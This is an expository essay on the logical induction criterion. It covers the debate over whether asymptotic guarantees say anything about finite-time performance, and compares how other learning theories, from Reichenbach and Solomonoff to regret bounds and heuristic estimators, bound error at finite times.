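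Conversely, replacing all of LIA's prices before day 3↑↑↑3 with zeros still leaves a logical inductor, because changes on finitely many days don't affect whether a market satisfies the criterion. A market can therefore satisfy the criterion and be worthless for as long as anyone runs it, while a program with no proof that it satisfies the criterion can match LIA throughout the same period. Both points are provable, and they support the critic's claim that he can infer nothing about finite times from the label "logical inductor" alone.

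### Whether any learner could do better

Kosoy responds to the complaint about pointwise convergence by arguing that convergence "neither should nor can be uniform". If two hypotheses first differ at a very late time, no learner can tell them apart before then.

To see why, suppose an observer receives one digit a day and has to predict the next. Under hypothesis k, the digit is 0 on the first k days and 1 from then on. Let N be a proposed day by which the observer should have learned to predict accurately, whichever hypothesis is true. Hypotheses N and N + 1 both produce 0 on the first N days, but on day N + 1 hypothesis N produces 1 and hypothesis N + 1 produces 0. The observer's probability for a 1 on that day is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points under one of the two hypotheses. The same argument rules out every choice of N. Kosoy adds that human brains have this limitation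 too, since people take longer to notice a complex pattern than a simple one.

The same is true in logic. A self-referential theorem priced at 60 cents or less on its own day can appear arbitrarily late in a list, so no computable logical inductor has a single day after which its prices are accurate on every list of theorems.

Another participant in the discussion stated the impossibility in terms of traders' wealth, arguing that after any given day, some trader can still increase its money by more than 1%. A thousand sentences could each give a different value for three digits of pi at an extremely distant position, and a market with no information about those digits would sensibly price each sentence at a tenth of a cent. But one of the efficient traders has a program that happens to contain the correct three digits. It can spend $1 on 1,000 shares of the true sentence and end up with $1,000.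 There are always more distant digits, so some trader can always do this later.

The participant concludes that a trader's profit doesn't show that the market made a mistake. In this example, the market's price was reasonable, and the trader had the answer built in. One can instead ask for a limit on how much each trader can multiply its wealth, with a larger limit for some traders than others, which LIA already provides.

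The same participant argues that pointwise guarantees are better than they sound because a single trader can exploit many kinds of error. One efficient program can look for contradictions between the prices of a growing number of sentences, search for proofs by many different methods, and test for many statistical patterns. For example, a program that is allowed n² steps has a million of them on day 1,000, enough to compare many prices. Once the market has stopped losing to this trader, it has dealt with all these errors together. The theory still gives no date by which this happens, and one trader can combine only as many tests as it can run efficiently, so it can't combine the tests of all efficient traders.

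The critic granted that uniform results were hard to obtain in this framework, but counted this against the framework. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced efficient traders and the goal of not being exploitable by them, so both are as open to criticism as anything else in the paper. The critic suggested that if the result cannot be strengthened in the most obvious way, the theory may be set at the wrong "resolution" for the problem.

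His suggestion can't make convergence uniform, because the example of the zeros and ones applies to any learner in any framework. It is a stronger objection to defining a logical inductor without numerical bounds. A stricter definition could require that a trader with a program of L bits and a budget of b dollars never gain more than a stated function of L and b. A version of LIA that weights traders by the length of their programs would satisfy this definition for a suitable function. The definition would exclude the market that charges zero until day 3↑↑↑3 if the function is small enough that some simple trader's gains would exceed it before then. It still wouldn't provide a settling rule.

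### When an asymptotic result is encouraging

Kosoy first responded that most of the essay amounts to a complaint that the results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe behaviour only in the limit. Kosoy wrote that the same is true of "half of theoretical computer science". On this view, LIA is an existence proof that a computable reasoner can have all the desired properties together, and nobody should judge it as a practical algorithm.

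An existence proof can be valuable even if the example is useless. However slowly it runs, the logical induction program shows that a single program can learn to predict theorems before they are proved, become coherent in the limit, and give undecidable sentences limiting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The critic had not claimed otherwise. His central claim in *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* is that these properties are too weak.

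Kosoy also gave an example of a field in which a method works well before theory can explain why. A basic theorem about learning from examples guarantees that, for any class of rules that is not too flexible in a precise sense, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the examples will eventually lead to the best rule in the class. Neural networks of a fixed size form such a class, and they can approximate a huge range of computations. Finding the network with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). In practice, people adjust the network step by step to reduce its errors, and this works well, though Kosoy wrote that "nobody knows why". Kosoy expects that logical induction likewise has efficient, still undiscovered counterparts that work on some large natural class of problems.

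Alex, whose argument ruled out a settling rule, gave the most direct rejoinder, which is that an asymptotic result is a good sign for practice only if it belongs to a type that usually comes with good results at finite times. An algorithm that solves a problem of size n in about n¹² steps is impractical, since n = 100 would take 10²⁴ steps, but its discovery is still an encouraging sign that a practical algorithm may exist. If a problem provably has no polynomial-time solution, however, an exponential-time algorithm for it is not evidence that the problem can be solved efficiently in practice. Alex thinks logical induction is roughly like the second case, except that the obstacle is computability instead of efficiency.

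Alex then makes a possibly better comparison, between logical induction and algorithms that make random choices. If such an algorithm gives the right answer two thirds of the time, running it a few hundred times and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. But if it is right with probability only 1/2 + 2⁻⁵⁰, the majority becomes reliable only after about 10³⁰ runs. Making each run faster would help very little, because nobody could complete enough runs. Alex expects the same of logical induction, with days in place of runs.

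The impossibility of a general settling rule is a theorem, and Kosoy doesn't dispute it. Drawing practical conclusions from it requires a judgement about which kinds of asymptotic result tend to be followed by useful ones. Kosoy's example of neural networks is a reason for caution about that judgement, since neural networks solve many problems of a kind that is intractable in the worst case. But people trust neural networks because they have seen them work, and the theorem about the limit adds little to that trust. The example shows that a method can work well despite a discouraging theorem, but it doesn't show that an asymptotic guarantee is evidence of good performance.

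Kosoy answered Alex by changing the application from formal logic to forecasting, which Kosoy cares about more. Another commenter called this a non sequitur because slow convergence matters even more in forecasting. The change does weaken Alex's argument as stated, since it relies on the distinction between provable and refutable sentences, and a stream of observations has no such distinction built in. But the change doesn't affect the critic's argument, which uses only the definition of exploitation. Kosoy's forecaster satisfies a requirement of the same form, as the critic said when he first saw the paper.

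### Where the two sides came to agree

For part of the exchange, the two were discussing different things. The critic set out to examine the 2016 paper's informal arguments for why its definitions are interesting and promising. Kosoy had no interest in those arguments and wanted to discuss whether the mathematics was a valuable discovery. To clear this up, IAFF User 240 asked Kosoy whether the criterion is satisfying after all, unsatisfying but promising when combined with something more specific, or neither.

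Kosoy took a middle position, agreeing that the property is in a relevant sense too weak by itself but giving two reasons to value the work anyway. The first is that proving even this weak property was difficult and is a necessary step towards stronger ones. The second is that the paper also contains a construction, which may behave better than the property requires.

At that point Kosoy believed that nobody had proved, or perhaps even formulated, a stronger property. A later comment in the same discussion corrects this with the inequality that limits a gambler's winnings. The inequality shows that more could be proved, as had been hoped. It also fits the critic's diagnosis, because it comes from tracking finite quantities in the proof that the forecaster exists. It doesn't follow from the definition, and other forecasters that meet the definition can violate it.

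The critic thought it "definitely possible" that ideas from the construction, such as merging many traders into one, would lead to good practical algorithms. But he said he would have been just as optimistic without having seen the theorems about exploitation. He distinguished LIA's method for combining traders, which might be useful at any time, from its working through an infinite list of them, which matters only in the limit. For practical purposes he would want results about a particular good order of the traders, since a theorem that holds for every order must also hold for orders that put nonsense first. Kosoy had proposed ordering them by simplicity, and the critic said he would be interested in the results.

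The participant who defended pointwise guarantees agreed with much of this. They use logical induction in research meant to inform practical algorithms, but think it unlikely that any practical algorithm will look much like a logical inductor. One reason is that LIA's market maker has to find a fixed point every day, which is very hard when the only thing known about the function is that it is continuous. They also agreed that the traders are best understood as a class of models, and that the 2016 paper is confusing when it relates them to ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models into a better one.

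The remaining dispute was whether the criterion helps in the search for better reasoners. The critic allows that it might serve as a minimum standard for any good method. He is unsure even of this, because good or fast performance at finite times might require some of the failures that the criterion forbids. Such a failure can be nearly harmless. The market that misprices "1+1=2" by a cent on every power of ten would lose a user only 9 cents by day one billion. Most users would accept such errors if allowing them made a program much faster.

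One participant hoped that logical induction, like Solomonoff induction, would prove worth studying even if it was impractical. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out, but it has several equivalent definitions and is optimal in certain senses. Logical induction has so far done less well on uniqueness, since two logical inductors for the same axioms can disagree forever. If the criterion defines rational belief about mathematics, it leaves much open, including which of two rational reasoners to believe when they disagree.

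### A standard for beliefs over time

The criterion applies to the whole sequence of price lists and to how they change as the deductive process releases more sentences. No single list passes or fails it, so it can't test what a reasoner believes on a given day. Some of the disagreement comes from reading it as such a test.

An efficient trader could exploit a market that charged a logical inductor's limiting prices, P∞, from the first day, even though such a market might seem to be the ideal reasoner. It would price every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0. No computable market can charge these prices, but we can still ask how traders would do against one that did.

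In the standard deductive process, the sentences released by day n all have proofs of at most n characters. On day n, the trader picks a false equation with more than n characters. On day 10, for example, it could pick "1+1+1+1+1+1=7", which has 13. No sentence released so far is long enough to contain the equation, so none rules it out, and it is true in some plausible world. Its price is already zero, so the trader buys n shares for nothing, and in that world they are worth n dollars. The trader repeats this every day with a new equation. It can never lose money, and its possible gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market.

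The market in this example is never wrong about a theorem or a refutable sentence, but it fails the criterion because it gives no weight to possibilities that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A market whose prices are full of errors for a million days can still satisfy the criterion if it responds properly to what the deductive process outputs afterwards. The criterion is therefore better understood as a standard for how beliefs should change as proofs arrive than as a measure of their accuracy.

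Some of the theorems relate a reasoner's present beliefs to its future ones. In one of the self-trust theorems in the 2016 paper, a reasoner on day n supposes that on a later day its probability for the nth sentence will be above 80%. Under that supposition, its present probability for the sentence should be at least about 80%, with an error that tends to zero as n grows. A logical inductor therefore comes to treat its later opinions as better informed than its current ones, even when it can't yet compute what they will be. This gives a reasoner on day n a reason to keep thinking, although the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be before the reasoner's trust in its later opinions is close to what it should be.

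## How other theories of learning treat the gap between the limit and finite time

Logical induction is one of several theories of learning whose central results concern the limit. Philosophers and statisticians were already asking in the 1930s how useful a long-run guarantee is to someone who has to act now. The theories they and their successors built differ mainly in what kind of error bound they give. Some give none, some bound the total error over an infinite future, and others bound the error after each round. The stronger bounds need stronger assumptions, several of which fail when proofs arrive late.

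### Theories that guarantee only the limit

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known defence of a purely long-run guarantee in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). His rule is to estimate an event's long-run frequency as the frequency observed so far. Reichenbach agreed with David Hume that nobody can prove this will work. But if the frequency has a limit, the rule's estimates converge to it, and if there is no limit, no other method can find one either, so someone who wants to know the limit loses nothing by using the rule.

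This argument supports far too many rules. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time in the long run, and someone estimates the frequency as if they had seen a billion tails before the first toss. Their estimate is about 0.07% after a million tosses, 35% after a billion and 69.9% after a trillion. This rule differs from Reichenbach's only by a correction that shrinks to zero, so it converges to the same limit and the same argument supports it. Reichenbach knew about such rules and preferred the uncorrected one because it is simpler. Simplicity is a reasonable tiebreaker, but it gives no reason to expect the simpler rule to be closer to the truth after any particular number of tosses.

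Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon addressed the practical side of the problem in "The Short Run" (1955). People act on predictions about finite stretches of events, such as the next hundred coin tosses. Even someone who knew the limiting frequency exactly could not deduce anything about those hundred tosses, because any hundred results can begin a sequence with any limit. So a defence of induction that appeals to the limit has to justify two steps, from a finite record to the limit and from the limit to a finite future.

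In "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967), the computer scientist E. Mark Gold describes a learner that receives data one item at a time, such as sentences of an unknown language, and names a hypothesis after each item, such as a grammar. The learner identifies the truth in the limit if, from some point on, its hypothesis is correct and no longer changes. This is stricter than requiring an estimate to get ever closer to the truth.

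The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* illustrates the idea with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. One method answers "yes" after the first black raven and switches permanently to "no" if a raven of another colour ever appears. It always ends up with the right answer about the ravens observed, and it changes its answer at most once. But the raven that prompts the change may be the tenth or the trillionth, so knowing that there will be at most one change doesn't let us predict when it will happen. The entry quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

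For other questions, there is no limit on the number of changes either. Suppose either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite set of observations refutes either hypothesis, since any finite number of swans could be exceptions. The entry's method starts with one hypothesis and switches whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. If it starts with "black", an unlucky order of swans can make it switch after swans 1, 4, 11, 27 and 64. The pattern can continue for any number of switches before the remaining swans are all one colour.

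No successful method has an upper limit on how many times it may change its answer. Suppose a method is given white swans until it answers "white", then black swans until it answers "black", and so on. It has to switch each time, because otherwise it would give the wrong answer forever if the current colour continued. The colours can alternate like this for any number of rounds before one continues forever.

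Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, defines identification pointwise, with a separate sample size N for each possible world. Some statistical problems allow a single sample size for every case. For example, 738 tosses are enough to estimate a coin's bias to within five percentage points with 95% probability, whatever the bias is, by a standard inequality for independent trials. But no fixed number of tosses is enough to decide, for every possible bias, whether the coin is exactly fair. It takes on the order of a trillion tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 50.0001% of the time from a fair one, and a coin could be even closer to fair than that.

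Lin argues that an inquirer should "strive for the highest achievable" of these standards of convergence. This principle supports part of the case for logical induction, since no computable rule can settle every sentence. It also counts against stopping at the logical induction criterion, since LIA shows that a stricter criterion with explicit bounds is achievable.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a limit theorem about disagreement in "Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information" (1962). If two people start with different probabilities for the same stream of observations, but neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, then each should be certain that their probabilities for the entire future will become arbitrarily close as they watch the data.

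For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and the truth is 70%. One observer gives the truth a probability of one half, and a sceptic gives it one in a million. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds have grown by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁴, and both observers are nearly certain of the truth. If the sceptic had started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would typically take about 6,800 tosses just to reach even odds. The theorem covers every initial probability above zero, so it can't give a single number of tosses that is enough for all of them.

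### A bound on the total error

In the coin example, the wait depends on how improbable the truth seemed at the start. Ray Solomonoff turned this dependence into a theorem in 1978. His predictor mixes the forecasts of all computable sources of data and gives each source an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the source's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If one of these sources really produces a sequence of zeros and ones, then

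the expected sum, over all days, of (the predictor's probability of a 1 − the true probability of a 1)² ≤ K × (ln 2) ÷ 2.

For a source of 100 bits, the bound is about 34.7 over the infinite future. An error of ten percentage points contributes 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of days with an error that large is at most 3,466.

The bound holds because the mixture includes the true source with weight 2^(−K), so it gives any stretch of data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives. If a forecaster's penalty is the natural logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's total penalty exceeds the true source's by at most K × ln 2, however long the sequence runs. The expected excess on each day is at least twice the squared error on that day, so the expected total squared error is at most (K × ln 2)/2.

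A finite sum of errors doesn't determine when they occur. Suppose a source produces zeros until day t and ones from then on. If t has a short description, such as 3↑↑↑3, the source has low complexity and the bound on total error is small, but the predictor makes its large error on day 3↑↑↑3.

No computable function of the source's complexity K gives a date after which the predictor makes no more large errors. The predictor's probabilities for a switch from 0 to 1 on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on add up to at most 1, and it always keeps some probability for zeros forever. So there are only finitely many days on which, after nothing but zeros, it would give a 1 even a 50% chance. If the switch comes on any other day, the predictor is wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Among the programs of L bits that finish, one takes the longest. If the switch comes on the day that program finishes,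 describing the source takes only a fixed number of bits more than L. But the program's finishing time eventually outgrows every computable function of L, so the last large error can come later than any date computed from the complexity.

The bound also depends on two generous assumptions: that the predictor learns each outcome before it forecasts the next, and that it has unlimited computing power. Someone who is unsure about a digit of pi does not have unlimited computing power.

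### Bounds that hold after every round

Prediction with expert advice does not assume that some hypothesis is true. In each round, N experts make forecasts, and the learner combines them into its own. The outcome then determines a loss between 0 and 1 for the learner and each expert. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert, and the aim is to keep this difference small.

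A standard method starts by giving every expert a weight of 1. After each round, it multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small fixed number, and the learner's next forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. If the loss is a convex function of the forecast (as squared error is), a short calculation bounds the regret after T rounds:

1. The total weight starts at N and never falls below the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−η × the best expert's total loss).
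2. In each round, the total weight shrinks at least by the factor e^(−η × the learner's loss + η²/8).
3. Combining these over T rounds shows that the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The bound is smallest when η makes the two terms equal, which gives √(T ln N / 2). With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the bound is about 186. If the best expert loses 4,000 in total, the learner loses at most about 4,186, regardless of the outcomes or the experts' behavior. For a million rounds, with η chosen for that length, the bound is about 1,858, so the bound on average regret per round falls from about 0.019 to about 0.002.

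This guarantee covers a definite number of rounds, and anyone can calculate it in advance. It doesn't ensure accuracy, because even the best expert may be inaccurate. It also requires either a finite list of experts or initial weights that add up to 1. With weights, the ln N in the bound becomes ln(1/w), where w is the expert's initial weight. For an expert with weight 2⁻²⁰, the bound after 10,000 rounds with the same η is about 279. The guarantee can therefore cover an infinite list of experts, but it stays weak for a long time for those with tiny weights.

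Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, bounds a different quantity. A learner has n labelled examples and a sequence of classes of rules, each more flexible than the one before, such as polynomials of higher and higher degree. A flexible class can fit the examples better but is also more likely to fit accidents. The measure of flexibility is the class's VC dimension h, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a true error rate of at most

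its error rate on the examples + the square root of [(h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) ÷ n].

The learner picks the class and rule for which this sum is smallest. The table shows a case with 10,000 examples and three classes, where there is a 95% probability that all three bounds hold. The error rates on the examples are invented.

| VC dimension | Lowest error on the examples | Allowance for flexibility | Bound on the true error |
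|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 9.6% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 25.2% | 28.2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The learner chooses the middle class, although the most flexible one fits the examples perfectly. IAFF User 240 argued that any order of the classes would lead to the best one in the limit, but that the order by flexibility is crucial in practice, and LIA's list of traders has no comparable order. Kosoy replied that the order in structural risk minimisation also expresses a prior expectation, because the bound is good only if a class near the start contains a good rule. Both were describing how results in practice depend on the order. The theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis expresses this dependence in a formula that includes the sample size, but the logical induction criterion does not.

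This guarantee assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the future cases. Mathematical sentences don't meet this assumption, because a deductive process settles the ones with short proofs first. A rule that works well on the first 10,000 settled sentences may fail on sentences with long proofs.

### What late feedback does to these bounds

The regret bound assumes that the learner sees each outcome before its next forecast. If every outcome arrives d rounds late, the learner can run d + 1 copies of the method in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. This multiplies the bound by only the square root of d + 1. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, a delay of 99 rounds raises the bound from 186 to about 1,858. A delay of 2,999 rounds raises it to about 10,200, which is useless because no learner can lose more than 10,000 in 10,000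 rounds.

There is no fixed limit on how long a proof takes to appear. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that such delays can make vanishing average regret impossible. In its example, forecasters predict one fair coin toss once, the next ten times and so on, and they learn each result only at the end of its block of predictions. The best forecast is always 50%, which gives a squared-error loss of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a loss of 1 per prediction on tails and 0 on heads. Each block is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so when the latest toss comes up heads, the gambler's total loss is at most about a tenth of the number of predictions so far, compared with a quarter for a forecaster who always says 50%.

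A second gambler, who always predicts tails, does equally well after a block of tails. To keep its regret low against both gamblers, a learner would have to favour the correct side of every fair coin before seeing the result. It will fail infinitely often, and each time its regret will be at least 15% of the number of predictions so far. Giving later predictions less weight fixes this example, but the problem returns if the blocks grow faster. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor considered coins that repeat 10^(10^k) times and concluded that fitting the weights to each environment would amount to building the answer into the learner.

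The EvOp algorithm compares two forecasters only on a thinned list of predictions. It adds a prediction on which they clearly disagree, then waits for the outcome before looking for the next one, much like the trader in the proof of provability induction. A large block of linked predictions therefore counts only once. EvOp then follows the forecaster with the best worst score against any rival. If some forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities on a subsequence, EvOp's performance there converges to that forecaster's. The theorem doesn't apply if the best available forecaster is good but doesn't give the true probabilities.

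Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor derived a waiting time. It requires a finite set of forecasters, a function g that bounds how late the feedback on the nth prediction can arrive, and a function h that bounds how long two forecasters can go without disagreeing. They calculate the wait by applying g and h alternately, with more repetitions for a smaller permitted chance of failure. If applying both once takes n to 2ⁿ, then starting from n = 1, the first five results are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65536. They remark that to call such bounds weak "is an understatement".

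This theorem can give a finite-time bound on learning because its user supplies a computable bound on when each outcome arrives. For theorems in general, no computable function of the sentence bounds the wait for a proof. When the outcomes come from running a universal computer on every input, some never arrive and g is infinite.

Useful bounds are also possible when delays grow without limit. According to *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020), a single learner that knows the delay of every piece of feedback can adjust how strongly it reacts to new information, using a calculation that includes an allowance for each piece still outstanding. This helps if the outstanding pieces stay few compared with the number of rounds. In the coin example, about nine tenths of the outcomes so far are outstanding at the end of each block, so the total allowance grows as fast as the number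 of predictions.

### Kosoy's incomplete models

Later criteria for limited reasoners combine parts of these theories. Kosoy observes that Bayesian methods need the true source to be among the hypotheses, while regret bounds do not require this but usually cover only short-term forecasts. Kosoy's alternative is an incomplete model, a set of probability distributions that fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. In one example, a noisy sensor with three possible readings gives a random reading three times in ten, so each reading has a probability of at least 10%. The model does not otherwise constrain what the sensor is measuring.

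Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose probabilities converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true source satisfies. The result resembles Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions but uses a weaker measure of closeness. Their theorem makes forecasts reliable for the whole future at once, while in Kosoy's, the user's choice of measure determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable.

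The requirement that no gambler exploit the forecaster is asymptotic, like the logical induction criterion, but one theorem in the proof gives a slightly stronger result. It applies to betting strategies whose expected profit, if the model is right, is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Against Kosoy's forecaster, the sum of such a strategy's expected profits over all days is finite with probability 1. Solomonoff's result also shows that a sum is finite, but it gives a numerical bound on the sum, which this theorem does not.

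### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

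- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent follows the hypothesis's advice in some of the rounds as a test, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t a BRIA can choose either a fixed payment or a payment equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. If it can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when the fixed payment is below one half and the fixed payment when it is above, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. This guarantee, like a logical inductor's, allows any behaviour in the first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory that gives the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture "cannot exist", and that the agent has to learn from a sequence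 of problems instead.

The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues construct does have finite bounds. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent adopts that bid as its estimate and follows the bidder's advice, and the bidder keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round. In one version they suggest, the allowance for hypothesis i in round n is 1 ÷ (n × i²).

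The bidders can lose only wealth that came from allowances, so the agent's total overestimation after T rounds is at most the total allowances given out by then. This bound is about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round, and about 24 after a million rounds. It holds for every sequence of problems. Low overestimation alone shows little, because an agent that always expects nothing never overestimates. The second condition rules out such agents.

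The construction also implies a finite-time guarantee for a hypothesis that always keeps its promises. Such a hypothesis never loses wealth, so its wealth is at least the sum of its allowances. Once that sum reaches 1, the hypothesis can bid everything it promises, and from then on the agent's estimate is never below what the hypothesis promises. The table gives the round by which this happens for two choices of allowance. The second choice, in which allowances shrink with the square root of n, also satisfies the conditions of the proof.

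| Place of the hypothesis on the list | Allowance 1 ÷ (n × i²) | Allowance 1 ÷ (√n × i²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 7 |
| 3 | 4,550 | 27 |
| 10 | about 1.5 × 10⁴³ | about 2,570 |

The larger allowances raise the bound on total overestimation after 10,000 rounds from about 16 to about 327, because the agent also gives more money to hypotheses whose promises are not met. The choice of allowance does not affect whether the agent is a BRIA, but it strongly influences how the agent behaves in the first few thousand rounds.

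These dates are possible because the agent receives every reward at the end of the round. An agent whose rewards depended on unproved theorems would have to wait for the proofs before it could update any hypothesis's wealth. Prompt rewards also let the agent run in only slightly more time per round than the hypotheses it considers, while LIA has no definite running time. The dates concern only whether the agent takes a reliable hypothesis seriously, so they aren't a settling rule for mathematical sentences.

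Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a measure for such agents. In one of their problems, the first option pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option an agent without access to randomness chooses, the other would have paid 1/2 more, so the agent's regret grows by 1/2 each round. A BRIA learns to choose the first option.

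Even with randomness, low regret can mean low reward. In another of their examples, an agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option receives 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while an agent that always takes the second receives 1/4 and has no regret. A bound on regret at finite times would favour the second agent, although it earns a third as much, so a finite-time bound is useful only if it limits the right quantity.

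Stuart Russell and his colleagues proposed bounded optimality, a criterion that applies directly to a particular machine with limited time. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that the machine can run would do better. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such programs are hard to design in general. They say they gave up good behaviour at finite times to get a criterion they could show how to satisfy.

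### Estimates without a sequence of days

Another line of work drops the sequence of days. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no further information, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. With proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

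Their guiding principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Writing G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given the arguments Π, one version of it requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is a part of Π. Asked what it would estimate after seeing more arguments, the estimator should give its present estimate. The self-trust theorems for logical inductors express a related idea with an error that vanishes in the limit. Here the equation has to hold exactly, for every expression and every set of arguments, so there is no waiting time.

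However, an exact requirement is useful only if an algorithm can meet it for good reasons. Christiano and colleagues note that an estimator might satisfy this equation by treating questions about its own output as a special case. They therefore also consider accuracy, which requires the average error over a chosen distribution of expressions to be zero. An accurate estimator can make large individual errors. If it always estimates 90 for the sum of twenty random digits, its average error is zero, but the actual sum typically differs from 90 by about 13.

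Even this can be computationally hard. For one problem, estimating the expected product of correlated normal variables, Christiano and colleagues show that computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computing an approximately accurate estimator is feasible under certain assumptions. Logical induction has an algorithm but no standard for finite times. Their principle provides such a standard, but they have no general algorithm that meets it.

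Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, distinguishes deductive estimates, which work from the structure of a problem, from inductive ones, which generalise from observed cases. For example, confidence in Goldbach's conjecture is inductive if it rests on the conjecture holding for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and deductive if it rests on the density of the primes. A deductive estimate can be available on the first day because it doesn't need a long record of observed cases.

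A deductive estimate may be very wrong. Wu estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids by treating the rules for rows, columns and boxes as independent, and gets about 0.00003. A more careful estimate that accounts for the boxes exactly gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. As Wu acknowledges, deductive estimates often come without provable bounds on their error. In his experiments on small language models, they were better than simple random sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, though a more refined form of sampling did better than both. These experiments provide only empirical evidence about finite performance.

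*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes the corresponding gap in logical induction, which provided no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task and no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do. The table compares what each theory bounds.

| Theory | Quantity bounded | What the bound depends on |
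|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach's rule | Nothing at finite times | – |
| Identification in the limit | For some questions, the number of changes of mind | The set of possible hypotheses |
| Merging of opinions | Nothing at finite times | – |
| Solomonoff induction | Expected total squared error | The complexity of the true source |
| Prediction with expert advice | Excess loss over the best expert after T rounds | T, the number or weights of the experts, and prompt feedback |
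| Structural risk minimisation | True error rate after n examples, with a stated probability | n, the flexibility of the class, and independent examples |
| EvOp (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor) | Waiting time, with a stated probability | A finite set of forecasters, and known limits on delays and on gaps between disagreements |
| Logical induction criterion | Nothing at finite times | – |
| LIA | Total gains of each trader | The trader's place on the list and its budget |
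| Kosoy's forecaster | Total gains of each gambler | The gambler's weight and its budget |
| BRIA criterion (Oesterheld and colleagues) | Nothing at finite times | – |
| BRIA built by auction | Total overestimation after T rounds | T, the allowances, and prompt rewards |
| Accurate heuristic estimators (Christiano and colleagues) | Average error, which must be zero | The chosen distribution of expressions |
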